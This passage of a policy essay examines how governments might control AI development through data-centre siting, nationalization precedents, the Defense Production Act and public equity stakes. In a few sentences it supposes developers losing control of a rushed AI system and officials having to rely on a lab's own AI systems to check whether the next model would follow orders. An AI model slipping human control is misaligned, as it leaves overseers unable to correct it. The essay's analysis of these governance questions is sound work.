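Congress could change this. It has already done so for natural gas, where a company with FERC's approval can build an interstate pipeline over local objections and take the land it needs. No equivalent law exists for data centres, and passing one would be a political risk. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. So the national government could override local objections to data centres, but only if legislators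 who answer to these voters agree.

### Who owns the machines

Companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of large AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) classified more than 500 systems and found that companies' share of the systems' computing power rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. Companies publish less about their systems than public bodies do, so the real shift may have been larger.

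Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a more recent dataset, tracks chips using sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

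The five largest owners are all American, which matters more for state power than how small the public share is. The US government can exert authority over most of the world's AI compute through these five companies without having to own any of it, an option no other government has.

The figures by country, such as the American share of about 75 per cent in 2025, are less certain, because American companies also build abroad and Epoch AI's ownership data does not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's July 2026 data covers more than 60 very large sites, working or under construction, only three of which are in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The sites covered hold roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, so most of it is elsewhere.

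### Territory without a frontier lab

The United Arab Emirates has land, energy and money to offer. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building a campus there that it will operate with several American companies. The campus is planned to reach 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE, a project for OpenAI. Epoch AI lists the first phase for 2029 but marks the date as a rough guess. Saudi Arabia is also competing for this business as American companies look into moving some of their computing abroad, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. Both countries still need American licences for the best chips.

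Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe has roughly 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. It projects that Europe's data centre capacity for AI will grow about tenfold, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Yet Europe's share would peak at 8 per cent in 2028 and then fall back to just over 5, because other regions are building too.

The European Union also plans "gigafactories", large computing centres paid for with public and private money. When the European Commission set out the idea in 2025, it expected each to hold about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Governments that help pay for a centre can reserve time on it for their own researchers and companies, which an ordinary landlord can't do. They could also use it to run open-weight models if the US government cut off access to American models again.

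### What a host can demand

A host government can put pressure on a foreign company by taxing its data centre, inspecting it, cutting off its electricity or sending in the police. But if it seized the site, it might get the chips without a usable model, because the developer could encrypt the weights or delete them remotely. The developer could also run another copy elsewhere, while the host would struggle to get replacement chips. Such threats are more useful for winning jobs, taxes or a share of the computing time than for deciding how a lab trains its models. They would be stronger if one country held a large part of a lab's computers, because the lab could not replace them quickly.

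The recall of Fable shows the limit of the power a government gains by hosting data centres. The US government's order bound Anthropic as a company, so a foreign government with Anthropic's servers in its territory could not have used them to keep Fable running for its own citizens.

According to *The UK Has 602 Data Centres* (Illingworth, 2026), Britain has 602 data centres, more than any country except the United States, but owns none of the 100 most popular consumer AI tools. The comparison is rough because it counts data centres of every kind and leaves out AI sold to businesses and armies. Google DeepMind, a frontier lab, has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American, and the British government has no vote as an owner on what the lab builds.

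Large data centres can also endanger the countries that host them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A Gulf state with a large data centre running American AI might become a target in a conflict that is mainly about the United States.

### Whether companies can simply build elsewhere

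Lokshin modelled the cost of producing AI computing in 85 countries and found that it differs by only 12 to 20 per cent. Chips make up most of the cost, and their price is much the same everywhere. Cheap electricity therefore gives a country only a small advantage, which modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel. Lokshin concludes that credible institutions matter more than cheap power. Buyers want stable rules, enforceable data protection, reliable power contracts and a host government on good terms with their own.

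Given these results, a company facing a hostile town could move to another stable place and pay little extra for computing, so a single local government has little bargaining power. Moving would be less helpful to a company that wants to escape government altogether. The countries where it could safely put billions of dollars' worth of chips mostly have capable states, and it would need such a state to protect the site and enforce its contracts.

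Washington can also restrict moves abroad through its export controls on chips. An American lab can leave Ohio for Texas without asking the federal government, but it may need a licence from the Commerce Department to put its best chips in Abu Dhabi.

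## Taking over AI development: the atomic precedent and its limits

Purchases, release orders, chip licences and building permits leave AI development in private hands. A government can also nationalize the work by bringing a company or project under state ownership or direct state command. The United States came close to doing this with atomic energy in the 1940s.

### How the atomic monopoly worked

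The US Army started the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, which was less than 1 per cent of American spending on the war. At its peak it employed around 125,000 people. Most of them built or ran factories, because about nine-tenths of the money went on producing uranium and plutonium for the bombs.

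The government owned the plants but hired companies and universities to run them. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The army chose what to build and who could know about it, so it controlled the project without directly employing most of its workers.

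Scientists had begun keeping atomic research secret before the army became involved. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, trace the practice to the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared that published research would help the Nazis build a bomb. One withheld result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

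Congress made the monopoly permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the sole owner of material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, along with nearly all the plants that produced it. Information about atomic weapons and their materials was automatically secret, no matter who discovered it, until the commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist working alone at a university could break the law by publishing an original idea, and anyone who passed on secrets intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

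The monopoly held better at home than abroad. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Under the 1946 act, the United States stopped sharing atomic information with Britain, which had sent scientists to work on the project, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors under licence. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no terrorist group is known to have one. This may be due less to secrecy than to the difficulty of making fissile material.

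Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 alone, about three times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. One campus planned for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington would cost more than two-fifths as much as the project. The army also had no atomic industry to buy out and was the only customer for the bomb. A government taking over AI would have to absorb rival companies that already sell to the public and employ tens of thousands of specialists.

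### Steel mills and encryption software

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because the workers were about to strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him the power to take the mills. The owners got them back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

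The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave Truman a lawful way to requisition property needed for defence if the government paid the owners, but his administration's lawyers considered the procedure too slow for the crisis. Congress let that part of the act lapse in 1953.

Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in the steel case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress opposes it. Truman lost partly because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants during strikes. No statute authorises a president to seize an AI lab, so an order to do so would start with much the same weakness.

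The attempt to control encryption in the 1990s failed for other reasons. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Bernstein argued that the rule stopped him from teaching the method or discussing it at conferences. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the program was a form of speech. The government relaxed its rules before the Supreme Court could consider the question, so the case left no binding precedent.

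In 1993 the Clinton administration also tried to shape the product itself by proposing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held keys that could decode them. Few customers wanted a telephone that officials could listen to, a researcher found a flaw in the design, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium because both require large facilities that officials can find. But taking over a lab would not retrieve copies of a finished model that others already held, so in that respect the model is more like encryption software.

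### From a single project to gradual control

The best-known proposal for an AI version of the Manhattan Project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that private labs could not protect their models from Chinese spies and that no start-up should control a technology with such military power. He expected leading researchers to move into a secure government facility. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

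Aschenbrenner also predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The wording is loose enough that a very large defence contract might satisfy it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the proposal as a ban on private work combined with a government-run project. Aschenbrenner's own version would allow the labs to take part as contractors, which would be closer to the arrangement with DuPont.

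The model of soft nationalization appeared the same year as an alternative to this prediction. Its proponents describe thirteen groups of measures, each running from ordinary regulation to something close to ownership. Some of the main ones are:

| Area | Mild form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Officials stationed inside a lab | Government approval of its chief executive |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
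| Customers | Identity checks | A government agency as sole distributor |
| Computing power | A register of chips | State ownership of the main clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment |
| Research | Sharing of important findings | Classification and state ownership |
| Finance | A minority shareholding | A full buyout |

Proponents of soft nationalization consider a full takeover unlikely for several reasons. American politicians generally believe that competition produces innovation, and a takeover would end that competition. Google and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have built their models into their other products, so separating their AI labs would be very difficult. The companies' owners would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. Most importantly, officials mostly want security, access and a say over dangerous uses, and they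 can get these without owning the labs.

These obstacles would matter less to a badly frightened government. Congress can change statutes and appropriate money, and has done both quickly in wartime. The argument therefore applies better to a government that regards AI as one important industry among others than to one responding to an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people.

The events of 2026 fit the gradual model fairly well. Officials have approved OpenAI's customers one by one, which already goes well beyond the mild forms of control. In mid-2026, the Cairo Review concluded that the United States was not close to formal nationalization, but that soft nationalization was under way. It lists four events that could push Washington further: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models,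 and a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review reads this as an early sign of contingency planning.

### What American law allows

Hegseth's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic raised the question of how much power existing law gives the government over AI companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act's best-established power would make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before its other customers, but with the same product. The act also lets a president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government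 rationed copper and aluminium in this way during the Korean War, but it has rarely used the allocation power since. In 2023, President Biden used a much milder part of the act to require AI developers to report on their training runs and safety tests.

Rozenshtein analyses two demands that the Pentagon might have made. One was that Anthropic supply Claude without its contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The act's rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government would argue that this was the same model on different terms, while Anthropic would argue that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no other version. Rozenshtein finds the question close, but thinks the broad wording of the allocation power gives the government some advantage.

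An order to retrain Claude to stop it refusing certain requests would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The FBI met a similar objection in 2015 and 2016 when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, although it was relying on a weaker law. Courts have also become suspicious of officials who claim vast powers under vague statutes. The Supreme Court had recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that reasoning. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a developer's choices about a model's behaviour as expression.

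Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week. Because refusing a formal order can be a crime, a company that received one would probably obey under protest and go to court immediately.

The act also depends on support in Congress. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would destroy the bipartisan agreement that sustains it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for steering the economy. In June, Trump used it for its traditional purpose, to address limits on munitions production, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports.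 He has also said it gives him enough power to deal with AI threats. Nobody has tested it on a frontier model, and as of September it was due to expire in December 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*.

None of the act's surviving powers lets the government take ownership of a company, and neither does the main economic emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to stop a foreign investor from buying into a lab, but it is poorly suited to taking over an American company.

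If Congress did authorise a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation", which normally means the market price. In June 2026, investors were discussing valuations of around a trillion dollars each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying both would cost about $2 trillion, more than fifty times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Regulation can also require compensation if it goes far enough. To decide whether it does, courts look at the financial damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* suggests that compulsory licences, limits on computing power or forced sharing of models could lead to claims for compensation.

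Secrecy would raise a separate constitutional problem. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not model weights. It clearly protects academic research. A law that made AI research secret as soon as it was produced would therefore restrain speech before publication, which courts allow only when the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

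Courts have rarely tested the atomic secrecy rules. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Prosecutors also avoid trials over leaks because proving that someone leaked a secret may require revealing more secrets. An AI secrecy law would face the same difficulty, and much of the relevant research is already public.

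So a president acting alone would have a weak case for seizing a lab. Congress and the president together could seize one if they paid for it and kept any limits on publication narrow.

### One project or several

Supporters of a single national project argue that rivalry makes labs careless. If a lab spends three more months on safety tests, a competitor may release first, so every lab has a reason to test less. A single project could pause for three months without falling behind a domestic rival. It might also be safer from spies, since the government's intelligence services could protect one site better than several companies protect many, and fewer people would have access to the weights.

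Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined these claims in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and found the effects hard to predict. A merger would end the race among American labs, but it might also alarm China into investing more in its own programme. A single site would give spies fewer ways in, but it would also be a much more valuable target, which could attract a determined attack sooner. Forethought was more confident that a merger would concentrate power dangerously, and tentatively judged it a bad idea for that reason.

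The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this worry, since officials had other labs to turn to. A government with a single project would have no alternative if the project's managers misled it or did poor work. Citizens would also lose competing labs that can criticise each other and employ each other's whistleblowers.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against the race to superintelligence that a national project would be meant to win. They start from the usual assumptions of the project's supporters, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeded. Developers in a hurry would also be more likely to lose control of the system. If the project did succeed, the few people in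 charge might have enough power to ignore courts and voters, and the United States would then lose the democracy it was trying to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears being left behind. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, a treaty has to let each government check that the other has stopped, but it doesn't have to overcome a desire to race. This checking is difficult because better training methods are much easier to hide than data centres. The argument has less force against a state project with a more modest aim, such as making all American labs slow down together.

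### The calls for takeover in 2026

By 2026 some people on the American left wanted nationalization for reasons that had little to do with China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give away models that are nearly as good. If investors give up on the two companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn their research into national laboratories supervised by Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres, as they do water and electricity.

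The plan would make compensation cheaper, since a failing company has a low market price. It would be much less useful for controlling a race, because it applies only if the labs turn out to be weak businesses. Schneier and Sanders also want the new laboratories to give up the pursuit of AGI and pay staff at civil service rates, and they accept that some employees would leave. Several readers of Schneier's website replied that taxpayers should not rescue the companies, and that they did not trust the present administration to run AI for the public good. Public ownership would not resolve the second objection, because it cannot guarantee that citizens control the state.

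The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to nationalize AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs control. Many readers took the column for a bailout plan, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take their companies. But the act's power to requisition property ended in 1953, and it had required the government to pay owners, as the Constitution still does.

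In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects every version of the idea, including government shareholdings, which both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had favoured, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Thierer argues that an economy discovers which technologies work through competition, and that officials who own part of the industry will end up choosing which firms and methods to support. He prefers general taxes and regulations. His argument is persuasive for ordinary products but less so as an answer to people who fear a catastrophe, because a market can learn from a failed product only if society survives the failure.

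Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare without committing to a takeover. Governments would fund regulators, require developers to share information, protect whistleblowers, help labs secure their model weights, and build the ability to test models before release. These measures cost much less than buying a lab, and a government that later took over a lab would need most of them anyway.

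### Whether the owner would be in control

The most detailed account of what might follow a takeover is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a thought experiment by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier lab. It assumes that the government can change any law that stands in its way. In the scenario, the Pentagon first forces Anthropic to hand over a finished model, which falls behind competing models within a few months. The Pentagon then demands the newest model and finds that it refuses some military requests because of its training. After a court battle, Anthropic has to produce a version that complies.

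The lab deteriorates as the government gains control of it, and by the end it is no longer at the frontier. Staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers resign, and their colleagues lose months working out what they knew. Investors worry that the state will take whatever they pay for, so the lab struggles to afford the computing power it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and secrecy rules then prevent some of the staff from talking to each other.

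The scenario depends on knowledge nobody has written down. According to jhallard, there is no reliable recipe for a frontier model, and the success of an expensive training run can depend on a few researchers' judgement. Many of these researchers are rich and chose their employer partly for its mission, so a government that seized the weights and data centres still couldn't make them do their best work. Meta hired leading researchers with enormous pay packages and still failed to catch up, which suggests that it is hard to build a good team even from willing experts.

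The Manhattan Project shows that brilliant scientists will sometimes work under military command. Those scientists believed they were racing Hitler, and a war or a major AI disaster might produce similar loyalty. The scenario also has the government attacking one lab while its rivals remain free to hire the people who leave. If Washington took over every frontier lab, as the boldest proposals imply, a discontented researcher would have to retire, move abroad or stay. The threat of resignation would then be weaker but still credible, because wealthy researchers could afford to retire.

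The government's position also improves as it gains its own experts. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory. The weapons programme continued because by then many other physicists in government laboratories understood the work. American officials have no comparable expertise in frontier AI, as the Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic's control over Claude showed.

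Automation could also weaken the researchers' position. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its research, and jhallard concedes that this may undo much of the argument. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people stops functioning under government pressure. If it came to depend on 15 executives supervising AI systems, the government could manage it like any other defence contractor, by replacing directors and threatening individuals with prosecution. A lab might then be easier to take over late in the transition than now.

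By that stage, though, the AI systems would be doing much of the work that researchers now do to understand and check new models. Officials could replace all 15 executives and still have to rely on the lab's own systems to check whether the next model would follow orders.

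## Sharing the gains: equity stakes, public funds and the tax base

A government needs money for every power it might use over AI. It has to pay experts to test models, buy the computing power they need, compensate the owners of anything it seizes, and keep an army. It can borrow, but lenders consider how much tax it is likely to collect later. If most income came from AI and a government couldn't tax that income, it would slowly lose the means to act, even if its laws stayed in force.

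### How far federal revenue depends on wages

The US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year. Payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, brought in about 35 per cent of this, the individual income tax 49 per cent, and the corporate income tax only 11 per cent. Wages make up about two-thirds of the income that individuals report. If they also account for two-thirds of individual income tax revenue, roughly two-thirds of federal revenue depends on wages (35 + 49 × 2/3 = 68 per cent). The true share may be somewhat lower, because rich people pay much of the income tax and get more of their income from investments.

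Automation could reduce this revenue, as an invented example shows. A country has a total income of $30 trillion, of which workers receive $20 trillion and the owners of capital, such as shares and buildings, receive $10 trillion. The government taxes wages at 25 per cent and capital income at 10 per cent, so it collects $5 trillion from wages and $1 trillion from capital, or $6 trillion in total. AI then takes over so much work that workers receive only $10 trillion and owners receive $20 trillion. At the same tax rates, the government collects $2.5 trillion from wages and $2 trillion from capital, or $4.5 trillion in total, a quarter less. The economy would have to grow by a third to bring revenue back to $6 trillion, and by then the government would probably be supporting many people who had lost their jobs.

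Raising the tax on the remaining wages would help only up to a point, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate that a government can collect at most *s* ÷ (1 + *e* × *s*) of the country's output from wages, where *s* is the share of national income that goes to workers and *e* measures how strongly they respond to lower take-home pay.

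Suppose *e* is 0.5, so that a 1 per cent cut in take-home pay reduces work by half a per cent. If workers receive two-thirds of income, a tax on wages can raise at most half of output, about twice the 25 per cent that American governments at all levels now collect in taxes. If they receive a fifth, the most it can raise is 18 per cent, at a tax rate of 91 per cent. Once their share falls below about 29 per cent, no tax on wages can match current revenue.

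These are shares of output, and Korinek and Lockwood point out that output might grow enormously. Total wages, and the taxes on them, could then rise even as their share of output fell. A government could still pay for everything it pays for today, but its budget would be small compared with the wealth of the companies it was trying to govern.

### What a government could tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood would shift the main tax burden from wages to consumption. A consumption tax also reaches people who live on their wealth, since they pay when they spend it. Replacing every American tax with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent. That is high, but existing governments could collect such a tax. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, which companies collect on what they sell. The United States has no national tax of this kind and would have to set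 up a system to collect one.

Taxes on AI fit this scheme if they fall on the final customer. A tax on AI services that people buy for themselves works like any other sales tax. A yearly tax on chips or robots makes companies build fewer of them, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid it as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces.

Consumption taxes would fail in a more distant economy where AI systems produced nearly everything and their owners reinvested nearly all the income, because little would be spent on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's choice to harvesting a growing tree: taking too much now leaves less for later, but taking nothing gives people no benefit. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent. Under another common assumption about people's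 preferences, and with AI capital that can grow by 20 per cent a year, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to wait.

The model assumes that a government can collect the tax. By the time the tax is needed, the owners of AI might be rich enough to resist it, or AI systems might be managing most of the accounts that a tax inspector would want to check. That is a reason to establish a public claim on AI companies earlier, while governments can still enforce one.

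### Three plans for public ownership

Shares are one such claim, and they also suit companies that have high valuations and no profits. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, so a tax on profits would collect nothing from it that year. Its shares are valuable because investors expect profits later. Korinek and Lockwood describe public shareholdings as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have jobs and pay taxes. If AI replaces workers, the shares should gain value as wage taxes shrink.

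The most ambitious proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, released on 18 June 2026. It would make every large AI company give half its equity to a public wealth fund, a state-held fund of company shares whose returns go to citizens. The company would do this by issuing new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, leaving existing owners with half the company. Whenever it later issued shares, including to employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number.

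The bill reaches well beyond the frontier labs, to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Nvidia would qualify, and so would the AI businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those three companies would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from the rest of their operations, which is very little time when AI runs inside products such as search engines and office software.

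In an April policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in both AI labs and companies that use their software (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5 per cent stake in the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped that other labs would give a similar share, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

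President Trump's idea is the vaguest. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, making the public partners in the AI revolution, and that "it would be a beautiful thing". The stakes under discussion would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Munis's *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (2026) reports that his officials disagreed about what to do with them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick favoured a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

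| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's offer | Trump's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | All with over $200 million in yearly AI sales | OpenAI, and other labs if they agree | Leading labs, not defined |
| Public share | 50 per cent | 5 per cent | Not stated |
| Compulsory | Yes | No | No |
| Votes | Yes, with seats on the board | Not stated | Not stated |
| Last reported status | Released in June, no cosponsors | Early talks in July | No published terms in June |

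None of the three is close to happening. Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026), and it will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The other two would probably also need an act of Congress. Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but no formal fund exists and a president cannot create one by executive order, according to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

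The principle that the public should own part of the AI companies has more support than any of the plans for doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI met Sanders in June and agreed with this principle, but not that the share should be half.

### What the shares would pay

In its press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders values the proposed fund at $7 trillion and promises each American more than $1,000 a year initially. Paying $1,000 to each of about 342 million people would cost $342 billion a year, or 4.9 per cent of the fund's value. The bill sets the payout at 5 per cent, less running costs. That rate is optimistic for a fund meant to last. Norway, which has the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, aims to spend about 3 per cent a year, the return it expects after inflation. At Norway's rate, the Sanders fund would pay each American about $614 a year.

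Finding the cash would be harder. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends unless Congress found it elsewhere. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $684 billion to give the public $342 billion. Nvidia earns large profits, but a lab that is losing money could pay dividends only by borrowing, raising more capital or spending less on research. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies stayed unprofitable, he replied that Americans could not lose money on shares they had not bought, which is true but does not explain how the $1,000 payments would be funded.

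A $7 trillion fund also implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) puts the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, at $3.6 trillion, including SpaceX's rockets and satellites. Half of that would pay each American about $263 a year at the bill's 5 per cent rate. Most of the promised dividend would have to come from chipmakers and cloud companies.

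OpenAI's offer is far smaller. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the latest reported valuation. At $1.25 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or $183 for each American. Anyone who sold their shares would receive that money only once. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 5 per cent of their value each year would give each person about $9 annually.

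Neither plan would raise enough to replace the taxes that automation might remove. If about two-thirds of federal revenue depends on wages, automation could put roughly $3.3 trillion a year at risk. Replacing that would take a $67 trillion fund yielding 5 per cent a year, nearly ten times the size of the Sanders fund. AI companies might grow that much if AI did most of the work. Until then, the fund would supplement the tax system.

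### Whether ownership would bring control

Sanders wants power over the companies as much as money from them. His bill would give the Treasury half of every class of share, so a founder whose special shares carry ten votes each could not use them to outvote the public. A seven-member commission would cast the public's votes and choose as many directors as the shares allow. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply, and no more than four could belong to one party.

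With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder decision, but it would need at least one other shareholder to pass one. Its directors could still have considerable influence, because the bill directs them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even where these conflict with the company's financial interests, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. A company whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit is worth less to investors seeking profit, so the more the commission used its power, the less the fund would probably be worth.

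Another clause would bar the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. The clause is meant to stop the government from running a cartel, but it would also limit the commission where central control might matter most. If the commission wanted every lab to delay a dangerous training run together, a company could argue that Congress had forbidden this kind of coordination. The government would therefore have trouble ending the race between the labs, even though it would own half of each.

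The commission might also be less independent than it looks. A president could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several commissions with similar protection while their lawsuits continued. A president who controlled the commission would have half the votes in every large American AI company.

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how little control ordinary shares can bring. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law on domestic chipmaking, into 9.9 per cent of the company. It paid $8.9 billion for shares that were later worth more than $50 billion, according to American Companies, though chip shares in general also rose. But the government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions.

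The government's real influence over Intel came from other terms of the deal. It can buy another 5 per cent of the company cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from selling them. In a 2025 deal over U.S. Steel, the government took a single "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions. A golden share in an AI lab could include a veto over moving model weights abroad, for example, and would give the government more control than 5 per cent of the ordinary shares.

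A state with strong legal powers does not need shares to block a product, as the recall of Fable showed. Shares could be more useful for getting information. A director sees budgets, training plans and safety problems before the public does. A well-informed director could have quickly corrected the Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic's control over Claude. OpenAI's offer would do little to inform the state unless it came with a board seat or a right to information.

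### Whether an owner would regulate less strictly

OpenAI discussed its 5 per cent stake while the White House was still deciding how widely the company could release GPT-5.6. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake would have a financial interest in its own decision on whether to limit a release. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth from the November price, a government holding 5 per cent would lose $6.25 billion on paper, and one holding half would lose $62.5 billion.

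DeHaven objects that a government cannot be neutral towards a company it partly owns, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies. David Sacks warned that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward".

The government's financial conflict of interest is real, but a 5 per cent stake would add less to it than these objections imply. The federal government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, so it gains when a profitable company grows. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and a separate state agency inspects the company's platforms. This works partly because the officials who check safety do not manage the shares. American officials reviewing AI models had no such separation in the summer of 2026, when several parts of the administration shared the decision under unpublished rules.

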